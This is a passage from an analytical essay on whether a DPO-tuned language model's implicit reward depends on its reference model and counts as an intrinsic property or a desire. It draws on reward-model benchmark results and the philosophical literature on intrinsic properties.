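Experiments with real models give an idea of how often changing the reference reverses the ranking of answers, as it did in the three-answer example. Most of the relevant ones date from 2024. Researchers ran them to find out how well implicit rewards predict the answers people prefer, but they scored the same tuned models with and without a reference, and in one case with the wrong reference. The results therefore also bear on premise 1, that the implicit reward depends on the reference model.

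### Scoring the same models with and without a reference

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Each item has a prompt and two answers, one of them verifiably better. The Chat category covers ordinary open-ended requests, and Chat Hard adds trick questions and polished answers that miss the point. Safety tests whether a model scores refusals above compliance for dangerous requests but not for harmless ones. Reasoning pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. A model earns a point whenever it gives the better answer the higher score, so guessing yields 50%.

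For DPO models the score is the implicit reward. In an appendix, the researchers scored the models again using only the tuned model's own probabilities, which gives the same ranking as a uniform reference. The caption of their table mentions ten models, but the table lists fourteen, of which these are six:

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
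| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

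The first two columns give overall accuracy in percent, and the last four give the change in points when the reference is absent. All fourteen models lost between 4.5 and 18.0 points of overall accuracy. Accuracy on Safety and Chat Hard fell for every model. Accuracy on Reasoning mostly stayed level or rose a little, perhaps because many of its pairs are programs that differ by only a token or two, and a competent language model assigns a higher probability to the correct program with or without DPO.

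These figures put a lower limit on the number of reversals, because accuracy can change only if some pairs change order. Mixtral's accuracy fell 18 points, so at least 18% of the pairs, weighted as in the overall score, reversed. For Nous-Hermes, nearly half of the safety pairs must have reversed. The true numbers may be much higher, because a reversal toward the correct answer cancels one away from it. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the smallest overall change, 4.5 points, but only because a large gain in Chat offset losses of almost 30 points in each of two other categories. It ranked eleventh of the fourteen models with the reference and first without it.

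Some of these reversals come from length. Lambert and colleagues point out that raw probabilities favor short answers, because every additional token lowers an answer's probability. Dividing by the reference model's probability removes much of this effect, since that probability also falls with length. The reversals still support premise 1 because the reference term changes the order, but not all of them reflect something the model learned from the preference data.

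The researchers also tried a "wrong" reference, a similar model with a different base, and accuracy fell to about chance. With no reference, all fourteen models scored 60% or a little above. The wrong reference probably did worse because two separately trained base models differ in many ways unrelated to the preference data, and the log-ratio includes all of those differences. The trial doesn't show how much the reward would change between two checkpoints of the same model, such as a base model and its fine-tuned version.

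A later benchmark, *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), allows a cleaner comparison because its DPO models share one known reference. A single language model wrote both answers in each pair, so the worse answer differs by a subtle error rather than by general quality. Each answer also has short, long and formatted versions. The researchers scored four DPO models from the Tulu 2.5 family, each trained on a different preference dataset, alongside ordinary reward models trained on the same data.

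| Training data | DPO, with reference | DPO, without | Ordinary reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1% | 54.4% | 60.1% |
| StackExchange | 59.9% | 53.6% | 56.9% |
| Nectar | 58.8% | 44.6% | 54.1% |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The implicit reward beat the ordinary reward model on every dataset when it included the reference model. Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 points, and two models then did worse than guessing. Length probably matters here too. Six of the nine style comparisons for each prompt compare answers of different styles, and a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get three of these right and three wrong.

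### Accuracy is not evidence of wanting

A defender of the implicit reward could cite these results in its favor. If accuracy is highest with the reference used in training, perhaps that reference is the right one and the others measure the assistant's desire badly.

In these results, the log-ratio predicts the labels best when it is computed against the training reference. DPO training fits this log-ratio to people's choices, so it should predict similar choices best. But predicting choices well doesn't show that the log-ratio also describes what the assistant wants. The best ordinary reward model on RewardBench scored 89.0, above every DPO model on the leaderboard. It only outputs scores, and few people would conclude that it wants the answers it scores highly.

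For the same reason, the drop in accuracy doesn't show that an assistant loses its desires when the reference is absent. The weights are the same in both columns of the RewardBench table. The experiments show only that the reference term changes the order of a substantial share of real answer pairs, so it has a real effect in the formula, which is what premise 1 requires.

### What evaluators do when the reference is missing

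Evaluators can't always obtain the reference. Lambert and colleagues note that some developers release DPO models without stating clearly whether the reference was a base model or a fine-tuned one. Their examples are Mixtral and the Qwen chat models, whose documentation says little more than that training used DPO. Both still did fairly well on RewardBench. But the three Qwen models scored only 54% to 62% on Chat in the main results, and they are the models whose Chat accuracy rose when the reference was dropped. A mismatched reference might explain this, but only in part, since they scored well on Reasoning.

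As a fallback, Lambert and colleagues suggested comparing the tuned model's probabilities directly. *RM-Bench* made this a convention in which evaluators set the reference's probability to 1 for every answer if the reference is unavailable. These values add up to far more than 1, so they can't form a probability distribution, but a constant doesn't affect the ranking. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well reward models handle reworded or noisy text, still uses the same rule.

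The fallback is convenient for engineers, but the RewardBench table shows how far its results can differ from those of the implicit reward. A leaderboard that used the fallback for only some DPO models would be comparing two different quantities.

### Two rankings from one tuned model

The benchmarks compare models with different training histories, but *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) varies beta while keeping the data and the starting model fixed. It uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with answers from various language models. GPT-4 scored the answers, so the labels record an AI's judgments and only indirectly people's. For each prompt, the chosen answer is the highest-scoring of four, and the rejected one is picked at random from the other three.

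The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, mistral-7b and tulu-2-7b. They checked how often the implicit reward and the tuned model's own probabilities each ranked the better answer higher on held-out pairs.

| Beta | mistral-7b: implicit reward | mistral-7b: own probability | tulu-2-7b: implicit reward | tulu-2-7b: own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 77.3% | 46.2% |
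| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

At a beta of 0.1, the tuned tulu-2-7b's implicit reward and its own probabilities must rank at least 31% of the pairs differently. As beta falls, the accuracy of the implicit reward barely changes, while the accuracy of the model's own probabilities rises from below 50% to about 70%.

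The reason becomes clear when the gap in implicit reward is split into two parts, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, do:

$$\text{reward gap} = \beta \times (\text{tuned model's log-odds}) \;-\; \beta \times (\text{reference model's log-odds})$$

A model's log-odds here are the logarithm of the chosen answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's. The second part is fixed, so the answer with the higher reward can remain less probable, as in the three-answer example. A smaller beta makes this less common. To reach a reward gap of 1, training has to shift the log-odds between the answers by 10 when beta is 0.1, but by 200 when beta is 0.005. A shift of 200 is usually larger than the lead the other answer had under the reference model.

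In practice, the further a model has moved from the reference, the less the reference affects the ranking. But the models that came closest to making the reference irrelevant were damaged, which is a problem for a defender who hopes to train a model that far. Liu, Liu and Cohan measured quality with AlpacaEval2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a set written by GPT-4. At a beta of 0.005, mistral-7b scored 12.36, down from its best of 16.25, and tulu-2-7b broke down altogether. Low values of beta made the probabilities of a few tokens collapse, above all that of the token that ends an answer, so answers tended to grow longer. At the best beta for each model, the two accuracies still differed by 15 points for mistral-7b and 23 for tulu-2-7b.

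### Why DPO seldom reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues had already found the same weakness in widely used chat models, whether trained with DPO or RLHF. On common preference datasets, most of these models gave the preferred answer the higher probability less than 60% of the time. Four models they examined closely did so only 40% to 42% of the time on one dataset. Preferred answers are usually longer, which lowers their raw probability, so these low figures don't show that the models leaned toward bad answers. After adjusting for length, the figures were 53% and 54%.

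They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share $\alpha$ of labelers prefers $y_w$, the formula for the optimal policy becomes:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer an answer and beta is 0.1. Perfect training then multiplies the reference model's odds for that answer by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model favored the other answer by a hundred to one, the ranking would stay wrong even at the optimum. Such cases were rare. For the same four models, the median ideal accuracy over a range of betas was between 93% and 99%, so real training stops far short of the optimum.

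The loss helps explain why. A reference model can favor the rejected answer by 50 units of log-odds when the two answers run to hundreds of tokens. With beta at 0.1, the tuned model's ranking then flips only when the reward gap reaches 5. By that point the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.007 and the weight on its updates from 0.5 to 0.007, so training has almost no effect on the pair before its ranking changes. Chen and colleagues prove that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be nearly impossible for DPO to correct, and they observed few reversals in practice.

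They regard the tuned model's own ranking as more important in practice because it governs the deployed model's answers. That is a good reason to look beyond the implicit reward when describing what an assistant does. Still, neither ranking reliably indicates the quality of the answers a model writes. Early in training, the accuracy of the model's own ranking rose along with the rate at which judges preferred its answers, but once the model had moved far from the reference, one tended to fall as the other rose.

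### Training against another model's probabilities

In their last set of experiments, Liu, Liu and Cohan changed the reference during training. In place of a copy of the starting model, they used one of two stronger models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The tuned models descend from neither. These are the best AlpacaEval2 scores over all values of beta:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral-v0.2 as reference | Llama-3-70B as reference |
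|---|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| tulu-2-7b | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

Each starting model did best with a stronger reference from its own family. With Mistral-v0.2 as the reference, tulu-2-7b performed worse after DPO than before, and at a beta of 0.1 or below it broke down. The researchers suggest that a reference has to be similar enough to the model being trained, but they had no good way to measure this. A shared vocabulary of tokens isn't required, since tulu-2-7b and Llama-3 divide text into tokens differently.

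Training mistral-7b again from the start, with a finished DPO model as the reference, gave a best score of 16.75, slightly above the reference's own 16.24. Removing the reference from the loss also produced a usable model, which scored 12.84 and gave answers about twice as long as those from standard DPO.

Because the tuned weights differ from run to run, these experiments don't test premise 1 in the way the benchmarks do. With Llama-3 as the reference, the implicit reward starts far from zero instead of at zero, because two different models assign different probabilities to most answers. It still compares two models, but it no longer measures how far one model has moved from its own starting point.

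### Why implicit rewards generalize poorly

Several groups had noticed that implicit rewards rank unfamiliar answers less accurately than ordinary reward models do. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The ordinary kind computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit kind adds up log-probabilities token by token.

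In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as chosen, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model, ordinary and implicit, learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the ordinary reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, almost always placing disagreement above agreement.

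The researchers use the training updates to explain why the result is so far below 50%. At each position in an answer, the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1. If two phrasings of the same idea begin with different but equally natural words, raising the probability of one can therefore lower that of the other. Training that favors one way of agreeing may make other ways of agreeing less probable. Similarly, training against one way of disagreeing may make other ways of disagreeing more probable.

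This counts against reading the implicit reward as a desire to agree, since someone who wants to agree doesn't usually care which of two equivalent sentences they use. But the experiment was artificial, with only eight answers in the training data. After training on UltraFeedback, the difference was much smaller. On reworded or translated answers, implicit rewards scored 60.2% and ordinary rewards 66.5%. On mathematics and code, which were unlike the training data, implicit rewards did better, scoring 72.0% against 62.1%. The RM-Bench results may fit this pattern, because much of that benchmark is also mathematics and code. DPO models also differ from one another. When Zang and colleagues restyled chat answers in five ways, the confidence of one DPO model, SOLAR-10.7B, dropped significantly every time, while that of Tulu-2-DPO-13B never dropped significantly.

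Razin and colleagues also tested the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They trained a model with a billion parameters to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, yet the model never wrote a correct route. This is possible because the reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model. With beta at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 needs at most a 22,000-fold rise in probability, which would take a correct answer from one in a trillion to about one in 45 million. So an answer can have a high implicit reward even though the model will practically never give it. That alone doesn't rule out a desire, because people also want things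 they can't do.

The generalization gap remained when Razin and colleagues left the reference model out of the implicit reward, so the reference model was not responsible for it. This result is compatible with RewardBench and *RM-Bench*, where evaluators removed the reference from models that had been trained with one. It also means that a score computed from the tuned model's token probabilities alone can be just as sensitive to wording as the implicit reward.

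## Whether the implicit reward is an intrinsic property

Premise 3 of the argument against is that a state of a system is not intrinsic if it depends on something outside that system. This looks true by definition if "intrinsic" means "because of how a thing is in itself, whatever else exists". But philosophers who have tried to make that phrase exact disagree about whether a property is intrinsic when it compares a thing with a number or a mathematical function. "The model's implicit reward" can refer to a property of this kind. If it does, the reward is intrinsic to the tuned model under a widely used test, even though half of its formula refers to something else.

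### What "intrinsic" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) sets out three remarks by the philosopher David Lewis that much of the literature starts from. First, a statement that ascribes an intrinsic property to a thing is entirely about that thing, while one that ascribes an extrinsic property may be about "some larger whole" that includes it. Second, a thing has its intrinsic properties in virtue of the way it, and nothing else, is. Third, perfect duplicates share all their intrinsic properties but can differ in extrinsic ones if their surroundings differ. For example, an exact copy of an uncle, formed by chance on an empty planet, would have the same mass but would not be an uncle, because it would have no nieces or nephews.

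Lewis took the three remarks to describe one distinction. The encyclopedia entry argues that they describe several, which all class mass as intrinsic and being an uncle as extrinsic but give different results in odder cases. The implicit reward is one of those cases.

Sider (1996), in *Intrinsic Properties*, defends an exact version of the remark about duplicates:

$$P \text{ is intrinsic} \iff \text{for any possible duplicates } x \text{ and } y,\ x \text{ has } P \text{ exactly when } y \text{ has } P$$

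The test covers duplicates that might have existed in other circumstances as well as actual ones. Otherwise, if only one copy of a model ever existed, even its price would count as intrinsic, because no actual duplicate could differ from it. The test also needs an independent definition of duplicates, because defining them as things with the same intrinsic properties would be circular. Lewis defined duplicates as things that match, part by part, in their most fundamental properties and relations, such as the mass and charge of their particles.

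Another test for whether a property is intrinsic considers a thing existing alone. In *Defining 'intrinsic'*, first published in 1998, Lewis and Langton (2010) call a thing lonely if it doesn't coexist with any contingent object (one that might not have existed) wholly distinct from itself. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had proposed, in effect, that a property is intrinsic if a lonely thing could have it. But a lonely thing has the property of being lonely, which is plainly extrinsic. Lewis and Langton therefore require four possibilities: a lonely thing with the property, a lonely thing without it, an accompanied thing with it and an accompanied thing without it. Being lonely fails this test because no accompanied thing can be lonely.

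Some contrived extrinsic properties, such as being either a lonely cube or an accompanied non-cube, still meet all four conditions. Lewis and Langton exclude these by testing only properties that are not disjunctive, roughly, those not patched together from more natural ones. They then define duplicates as things that share the properties that pass, and use the duplication test for all other properties.

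### Essential properties and spatial boundaries

An intrinsic property need not be essential, since a thing may be able to exist without it. A stone's mass is intrinsic even though it would change if the stone lost a chip. Similarly, a model's weights aren't extrinsic just because further training could change them.

A property can also be essential without being intrinsic. Francescotti, in *Intrinsic/Extrinsic*, discusses the view that a person could not have come from a different fertilized egg. He argues that if this is right, the person's origin is essential but still extrinsic, because it ties the person to a distinct object. Similarly, even if a tuned model could not have come from a different DPO run, as a defender of the implicit reward might say, coming from that run would be an essential property of the model but not an intrinsic one.

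"Intrinsic" does not mean "inside a certain region of space". A swallowed coin is inside a person but is not part of the person. Similarly, storing the tuned model and the reference model on the same disk does not make the ratio between them intrinsic to the tuned model, though the ratio may be intrinsic to the pair, Lewis's "larger whole". A less obvious case is the property of being a house, which depends partly on what surrounds a thing. *Intrinsic Properties and Combinatorial Principles* (Weatherson 2001) reports Sider's example of a house minus one window ledge. That object is not a house, because it is only a large part of one, but it would be a house if the ledge did not exist.

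A relation between a thing's own parts, however, can be intrinsic, as when a person's legs are longer than their arms. The implicit reward is a ratio of two quantities, so whether it is intrinsic depends on whether both belong to the assistant.

### Three properties with one name

"The model's implicit reward" can refer to at least three properties. The poem example can illustrate the differences, with beta set to 1 and a tuned model that gives praise a probability of 0.5.

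- The **fixed-reference property** is having a certain log-ratio to one specified probability function. Function A, for example, is the one that reference A computes, which gives praise 0.7. The tuned model's log-ratio to it for praise is about −0.34.
- The **training-reference property** is having a certain log-ratio to whatever model served as the reference in the tuned model's own training.
- The model's **own distribution** is the set of probabilities it gives to answers. It is not really the implicit reward, but the statement in the 2023 paper that the policy network represents the reward invites people to confuse the two.

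Sider finds a similar ambiguity in the phrase "being a duplicate of b", where b is a particular black marble. It can mean matching b as b actually is, or matching b however b is in the situation being considered. If someone painted b white, an unchanged black marble would keep the first property, because the standard is fixed, but lose the second. Sider concludes that the first property is intrinsic and the second is extrinsic. The fixed-reference property is like the first, and the training-reference property is like the second.

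### Two identical weight files

Suppose two developers run DPO separately. One uses reference A and labelers who mostly prefer criticism to praise, while the other uses reference B and labelers who mostly prefer praise. If the labelers' preferences have the right strength, ideal training produces the same policy in both runs, the tuned model of the poem example. Suppose the weights are also bit-for-bit identical. This is very unlikely in practice, but the duplication test requires only that it be possible. Both developers then delete their reference models and run their weight files, file A and file B, with the same software on matching computers.

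| Property, for the answer "praise" | File A | File B | Could duplicates differ? | Could a lonely model have it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio to function A | −0.34 | −0.34 | No | Yes |
| Log-ratio to the reference used in its own training | −0.34 | 0.51 | Yes | No |
| Own probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | Yes |

The training-reference property fails both tests. The two running models are duplicates, but praise has the lowest reward of the three answers for one model and the highest for the other. A model that had always been alone in its world would have had no reference model in training, so it could not have a log-ratio to one.

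The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the tuned model's own earlier state, but it is a separate file, so the implicit reward does not compare the model with itself. Even if we ignore the copy and compare the network with its own past, many definitions of "intrinsic" exclude other times as well as other objects. Eddon (2011), in *Intrinsicality and Hyperintensionality*, quotes one by Peter Vallentyne, on which having an intrinsic property at a time depends only on what the thing is like at that time. On this definition, a child's growth since last year is not intrinsic, although it involves no one else.

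The model's own distribution passes both tests, provided "the model" means a running copy. A weight file is only a list of numbers, and different programs could compute different probabilities from it. A running copy includes the program, so two exact duplicates under the same laws of nature would assign the same probabilities to every answer. The distribution is therefore a good candidate for an intrinsic property of the assistant, but it leaves out the comparison with the reference model that defines the implicit reward.

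Deleting the reference model also leaves the running copy unchanged. The tuned model becomes a model whose reference no longer exists, but this is what the philosopher Peter Geach called a "mere Cambridge change", in which a new description comes to fit something that has not really changed. The encyclopedia entry describes a similar case, in which Xanthippe became a widow when Socrates died.

### How the fixed-reference property passes

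The fixed-reference property is harder to classify. A reference model is a physical thing that a developer can delete, but the probability function it computes is a mathematical object. Deleting the file doesn't destroy the function, just as burning a book of logarithms doesn't destroy the logarithms. On the common view that mathematical objects exist necessarily, function A exists in every possible situation and always assigns praise a probability of 0.7.

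It follows that

$$\log \frac{\pi(\text{praise})}{0.7} = \log \frac{0.5}{0.7} \iff \pi(\text{praise}) = 0.5$$

In every possible situation, a model has this log-ratio to function A exactly when it gives praise a probability of 0.5. Philosophers call such properties necessarily coextensive. If duplicates can't differ in their own probabilities, they can't differ in their log-ratio to function A either, so the duplication test counts both properties as intrinsic.

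Imagining the model alone gives the same result. Weatherson explains that only contingent things prevent an object from being lonely. Function A is not contingent, so a model that exists with only function A is still lonely. A lonely model can have the log-ratio or lack it, and so can a model that exists alongside other contingent things.

If these tests are right, premise 3 is false as it stands. The fixed-reference property depends on function A in the sense the first section required, because function A's probability is a term in the formula. Function A is not part of the assistant, but the property is still intrinsic.

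Other accounts avoid this result by defining intrinsic properties in terms of why a thing has them. Francescotti quotes one by Gideon Rosen, on which a property is intrinsic only if, whenever a thing has or lacks it in virtue of some fact, everything that fact contains is part of the thing. The tuned model has its log-ratio to function A partly in virtue of the fact that function A gives praise 0.7. That fact contains function A, which is not part of the model, so the log-ratio is extrinsic.

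Marshall, in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*, gives a similar example: the property of being made of tin and such that there is a number. If numbers exist necessarily, every possible thing made of tin has this property, and nothing else does. The duplication test therefore gives the same result for this property and for being made of tin, although only being made of tin seems intrinsic. Like the log-ratio, the longer property combines an intrinsic property with a necessary fact about something else. For the log-ratio, the intrinsic property is giving praise a probability of 0.5, and the necessary fact is that function A gives it 0.7.

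### The dispute over coexisting with a number

Whether the fixed-reference property is intrinsic therefore depends on how we treat its necessary part. Philosophers call a property indiscriminately necessary if everything must have it. Francescotti's example is coexisting with the number 9. If numbers exist necessarily, everything has this property, so duplicates never differ in it and it counts as intrinsic under the duplication test, although it seems to concern a relation to a number.

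Sider accepts the result, arguing that whether an object has such a property "does not depend in any natural sense on what other objects are like", because everything has it regardless. Vallentyne similarly argued that if a thing cannot lack a property, its having that property does not really depend on anything outside it. Sider also regards "intrinsic" as partly a technical term. A definition should classify clear cases correctly and be useful for philosophers' purposes, and he thinks the duplication test does both.

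Francescotti draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of variation. He argues that if a thing can't exist without being related to the number 9, it depends on something else to an extreme degree. Eddon adds that we ordinarily judge some properties intrinsic and others not, even when they necessarily go together, so an account that can't do this is too coarse. Sider suggests that there may be more than one notion of the intrinsic, and that the duplication test captures one of them. Eddon replies that this defense could rescue almost any definition. For example, Kim's supporters could say that his definition captures a special notion on which being lonely is intrinsic.

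Bader's *Towards a hyperintensional theory of intrinsicality* gives an argument that relies less on intuitions about numbers. Being lonely and not being lonely are both extrinsic properties. Everything must be one or the other, so being "lonely or not lonely" is an indiscriminately necessary property, and the duplication test classifies it as intrinsic. Bader finds it implausible that combining two purely extrinsic properties could yield an intrinsic one. He concludes that we need to know how a thing has a property as well as whether it has it. An accompanied stone, for example, is "lonely or not lonely" because it has company. On this view, passing the duplication test is necessary for being intrinsic but not sufficient.

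Accounts like Rosen's also face objections. The encyclopedia entry reports one from Marshall about the set whose only member is Barack Obama. The set plausibly exists because Obama does, but on a common view members are not parts of their sets. Rosen's definition then implies that existing is not an intrinsic property, which Marshall considers wrong. One repair allows the explaining fact to contain anything on which the thing's existence depends. That repair would not make the log-ratio intrinsic, because the tuned model's existence doesn't depend on function A.

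A defender of the implicit reward could also object that giving praise a probability of 0.5 seems to relate the model to the number 0.5, which is not part of the model either. If relations to abstract objects make a property extrinsic, the model's own distribution would be extrinsic too, and so would an apple's mass in kilograms. The best reply is that the number only labels the state, which we can also describe by saying that the model is as likely to praise the poem as not. If we remove function A from the log-ratio in the same way, we are left with the same fact about the model's own distribution, which contains no reward.

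The critics of the duplication test have the better case about what people ordinarily mean by "intrinsic", but it would be rash to rest the argument against the implicit reward on that alone. Philosophers of mind often ask whether two people who are exactly alike must have the same beliefs, and Sider points out that the duplication test suits this question well. A defender of the implicit reward can reasonably ask for the same standard for an assistant's desires.

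### A reward for every reference

Suppose the defender is right that the fixed-reference property is intrinsic. The reasoning that makes the log-ratio to function A intrinsic applies equally to any other probability function that gives each answer a probability above zero. The tuned model also has a log-ratio to reference B's function, to the uniform function and to countless functions that no network has ever computed. By the duplication test, these are all as intrinsic as the log-ratio to function A.

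These properties also conflict. The log-ratio is highest for criticism against function A, highest for praise against function B, and equal for all three answers against the model's own distribution. If having such a property meant wanting the answer with the highest log-ratio, the assistant would simultaneously want most to criticize the poem, want most to praise it, and be indifferent among the answers.

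A person's height shows why these properties are uninformative. A woman who is 170 centimeters tall is ten centimeters above 160 and ten below 180. Any exact duplicate of her would share both properties, so both pass the test. Neither shows that she is tall or short unless we have a reason to use 160 or 180 as the standard. Both follow from her height by arithmetic and tell us nothing more about her, just as every fixed-reference property of the tuned model follows by arithmetic from the model's own distribution.

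The defender must say what makes a reference the right one before calling one of these log-ratios *the* implicit reward of the assistant. If a reference is right because the developer used it in training, then the identical files A and B have different rewards, so the property is the training-reference property, which is extrinsic. The defender could instead appeal to Lewis's idea that some properties are more natural than others. If any function is special for that reason, it is probably the uniform one, but choosing it replaces the implicit reward with the tuned model's own ranking of answers. The remaining possibility is that something within the assistant determines the reference. This would have to be a feature of the particular system, because nothing in the log-ratios does so.

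### Rewording premise 3

Premise 3 should therefore not say that whatever depends on something outside a system fails to be intrinsic to it. "Depends" covers the fixed-reference property, about which the accounts disagree. The premise can use a weaker principle that both sides accept:

> A system does not have a state intrinsically if an exact duplicate of the system could lack that state because of something outside the duplicate.

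By Sider's definition of "intrinsic", a property is extrinsic if duplicates can differ in it. Bader rejects the definition but agrees with that claim, so the new premise avoids the dispute about numbers.

Its last clause deals with properties such as being this very file. File B is an exact duplicate of file A but is not file A, so the duplication test makes such identity properties extrinsic, whereas Eddon holds that they are intrinsic. The clause leaves the question open, because nothing outside file B makes it a different file from file A. By contrast, the two files' training-reference rewards differ because of the two reference models.

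The premise also differs from the original in that a system now has a state intrinsically, whereas before the state itself was intrinsic. Figdor, in *What's the Use of an Intrinsic Property?*, argues that philosophers have spent too much effort sorting properties into two kinds, because one thing can have a property intrinsically while another has it extrinsically. Francescotti's example is the property of being accompanied by a dog named Fido, which Fido has all by himself but his owner has only because of Fido. The wording matters for language models because developers can build assistants differently, and a larger system might contain something that an ordinary deployment lacks.

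With this change, premise 1 must specify that the implicit reward is the log-ratio to the reference used in training, because no fixed function is a better candidate than its rivals for the assistant's own standard. Premise 2 is still necessary because if a system contained its reference model, a duplicate would contain an identical one, and the two systems could not differ in reward as file A and file B do.

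## Whether the implicit reward is a fact about training history

A defender of the implicit reward can admit that the log-ratio between the tuned model and the reference used in its training is an extrinsic property, and still hold that it belongs to the assistant. A genuine banknote and a perfect forgery are physically alike, but only the genuine one is money, because of where it came from. If desires also depend on their origin, the training reference might be the right standard because it helped make the assistant what it is.

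This reply assumes that an assistant's training picks out a single reference model, and that a state's history can help determine what the state is. Some philosophers have made a serious case for the second assumption, but the first is false of many real models.

### One number per preference pair

A reference model affects the DPO loss through just one number for each preference pair. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AIPO*, bring this out by regrouping the terms of the loss:

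$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\big], \qquad s_\pi = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}$$

For any model, $s$ measures how strongly it favors the chosen answer over the rejected one. The tuned model's value, $s_\theta$, changes with every update. The reference model's value, $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a constant offset that sets how far the tuned model must favor the chosen answer before the loss on that pair becomes small. Suppose a labeler in the poem example chose criticism over praise. Reference A makes praise seven times as likely as criticism, so the offset is $\log(1/7)$, or −1.95. The tuned model makes praise 2.5 times as likely, so $s_\theta$ is −0.92. The difference, 1.03, is the gap in implicit reward.

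A developer can save memory by computing the reference model's part of the loss before training. A standard training library, documented in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, has a setting that does this for the whole training set, after which the reference model "does not need to be kept in memory". The developer could then delete the reference model's file before the first update. Ettinger and colleagues used 200,000 preference pairs for the thinking version of Olmo 3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The precomputed offsets for that many pairs take up less than a megabyte, whereas the weights of a 7-billion-parameter reference model take up about 14 gigabytes.

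Nothing else about the reference model affects the loss. Suppose that all the training pairs compare praise with criticism, and that a developer replaces reference A with reference C, which gives praise, a mixed verdict and criticism probabilities of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.05. Like A, C makes praise seven times as likely as criticism, so the offsets are the same. If the tuned model starts from the same weights, training produces the same assistant. Yet the mixed verdict has a higher implicit reward than praise when measured against A (0.41 versus −0.34) and a lower one when measured against C (−0.69 versus 0.36). It is a fact about the training history that the developer loaded A and not C. But the defender privileged A because of its effect on the assistant, and C would have had the same effect.

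In most runs the reference model also has a larger causal role, because the tuned model starts as a copy of it. But the starting weights and the reference are separate inputs, and some researchers have trained models against references that those models weren't derived from. Every training method, including those that define no reward, starts from some set of weights, so being the starting point doesn't make a model a standard for what the assistant wants.

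Even with complete records, we sometimes can't tell which reference a run used. Shen and colleagues multiply each offset by $1 + \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is positive, and describe the result as ordinary DPO with an extra margin that varies from pair to pair. The same loss can also be described as ordinary DPO with a reference proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1+\alpha}$, an exaggerated version of the original that nobody ran as a model. Both descriptions match every calculation the computer performed, but they give the tuned model different implicit rewards.

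Training history also gives a reason to privilege the model that wrote the answers in the preference pairs. In the standard recipe, that model is the reference, but developers often reuse public datasets whose answers other models wrote. Rafailov and colleagues call the unavailable source of such answers the "true reference distribution" and treat the reference they train as a substitute for it. If history is the reason to privilege a model, it is not obvious why that model should be the substitute.

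### References that change during training

In some training runs the reference doesn't stay frozen. As DPO moves a model away from its reference, the quality of the model's answers eventually starts to fall. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, suspected that the shape of the loss contributes to this. Once the gap in reward is large, the loss curve is nearly flat, so training has trouble reversing a drift that has begun to lower the probability of good answers. Their remedy is to keep updating the reference, in one of two ways:

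- A **soft update** mixes the tuned model's weights into the reference at every step, so that the new reference is $\alpha$ parts tuned model and $1-\alpha$ parts old reference.
- A **hard update** replaces the reference with a copy of the tuned model after a set number of steps.

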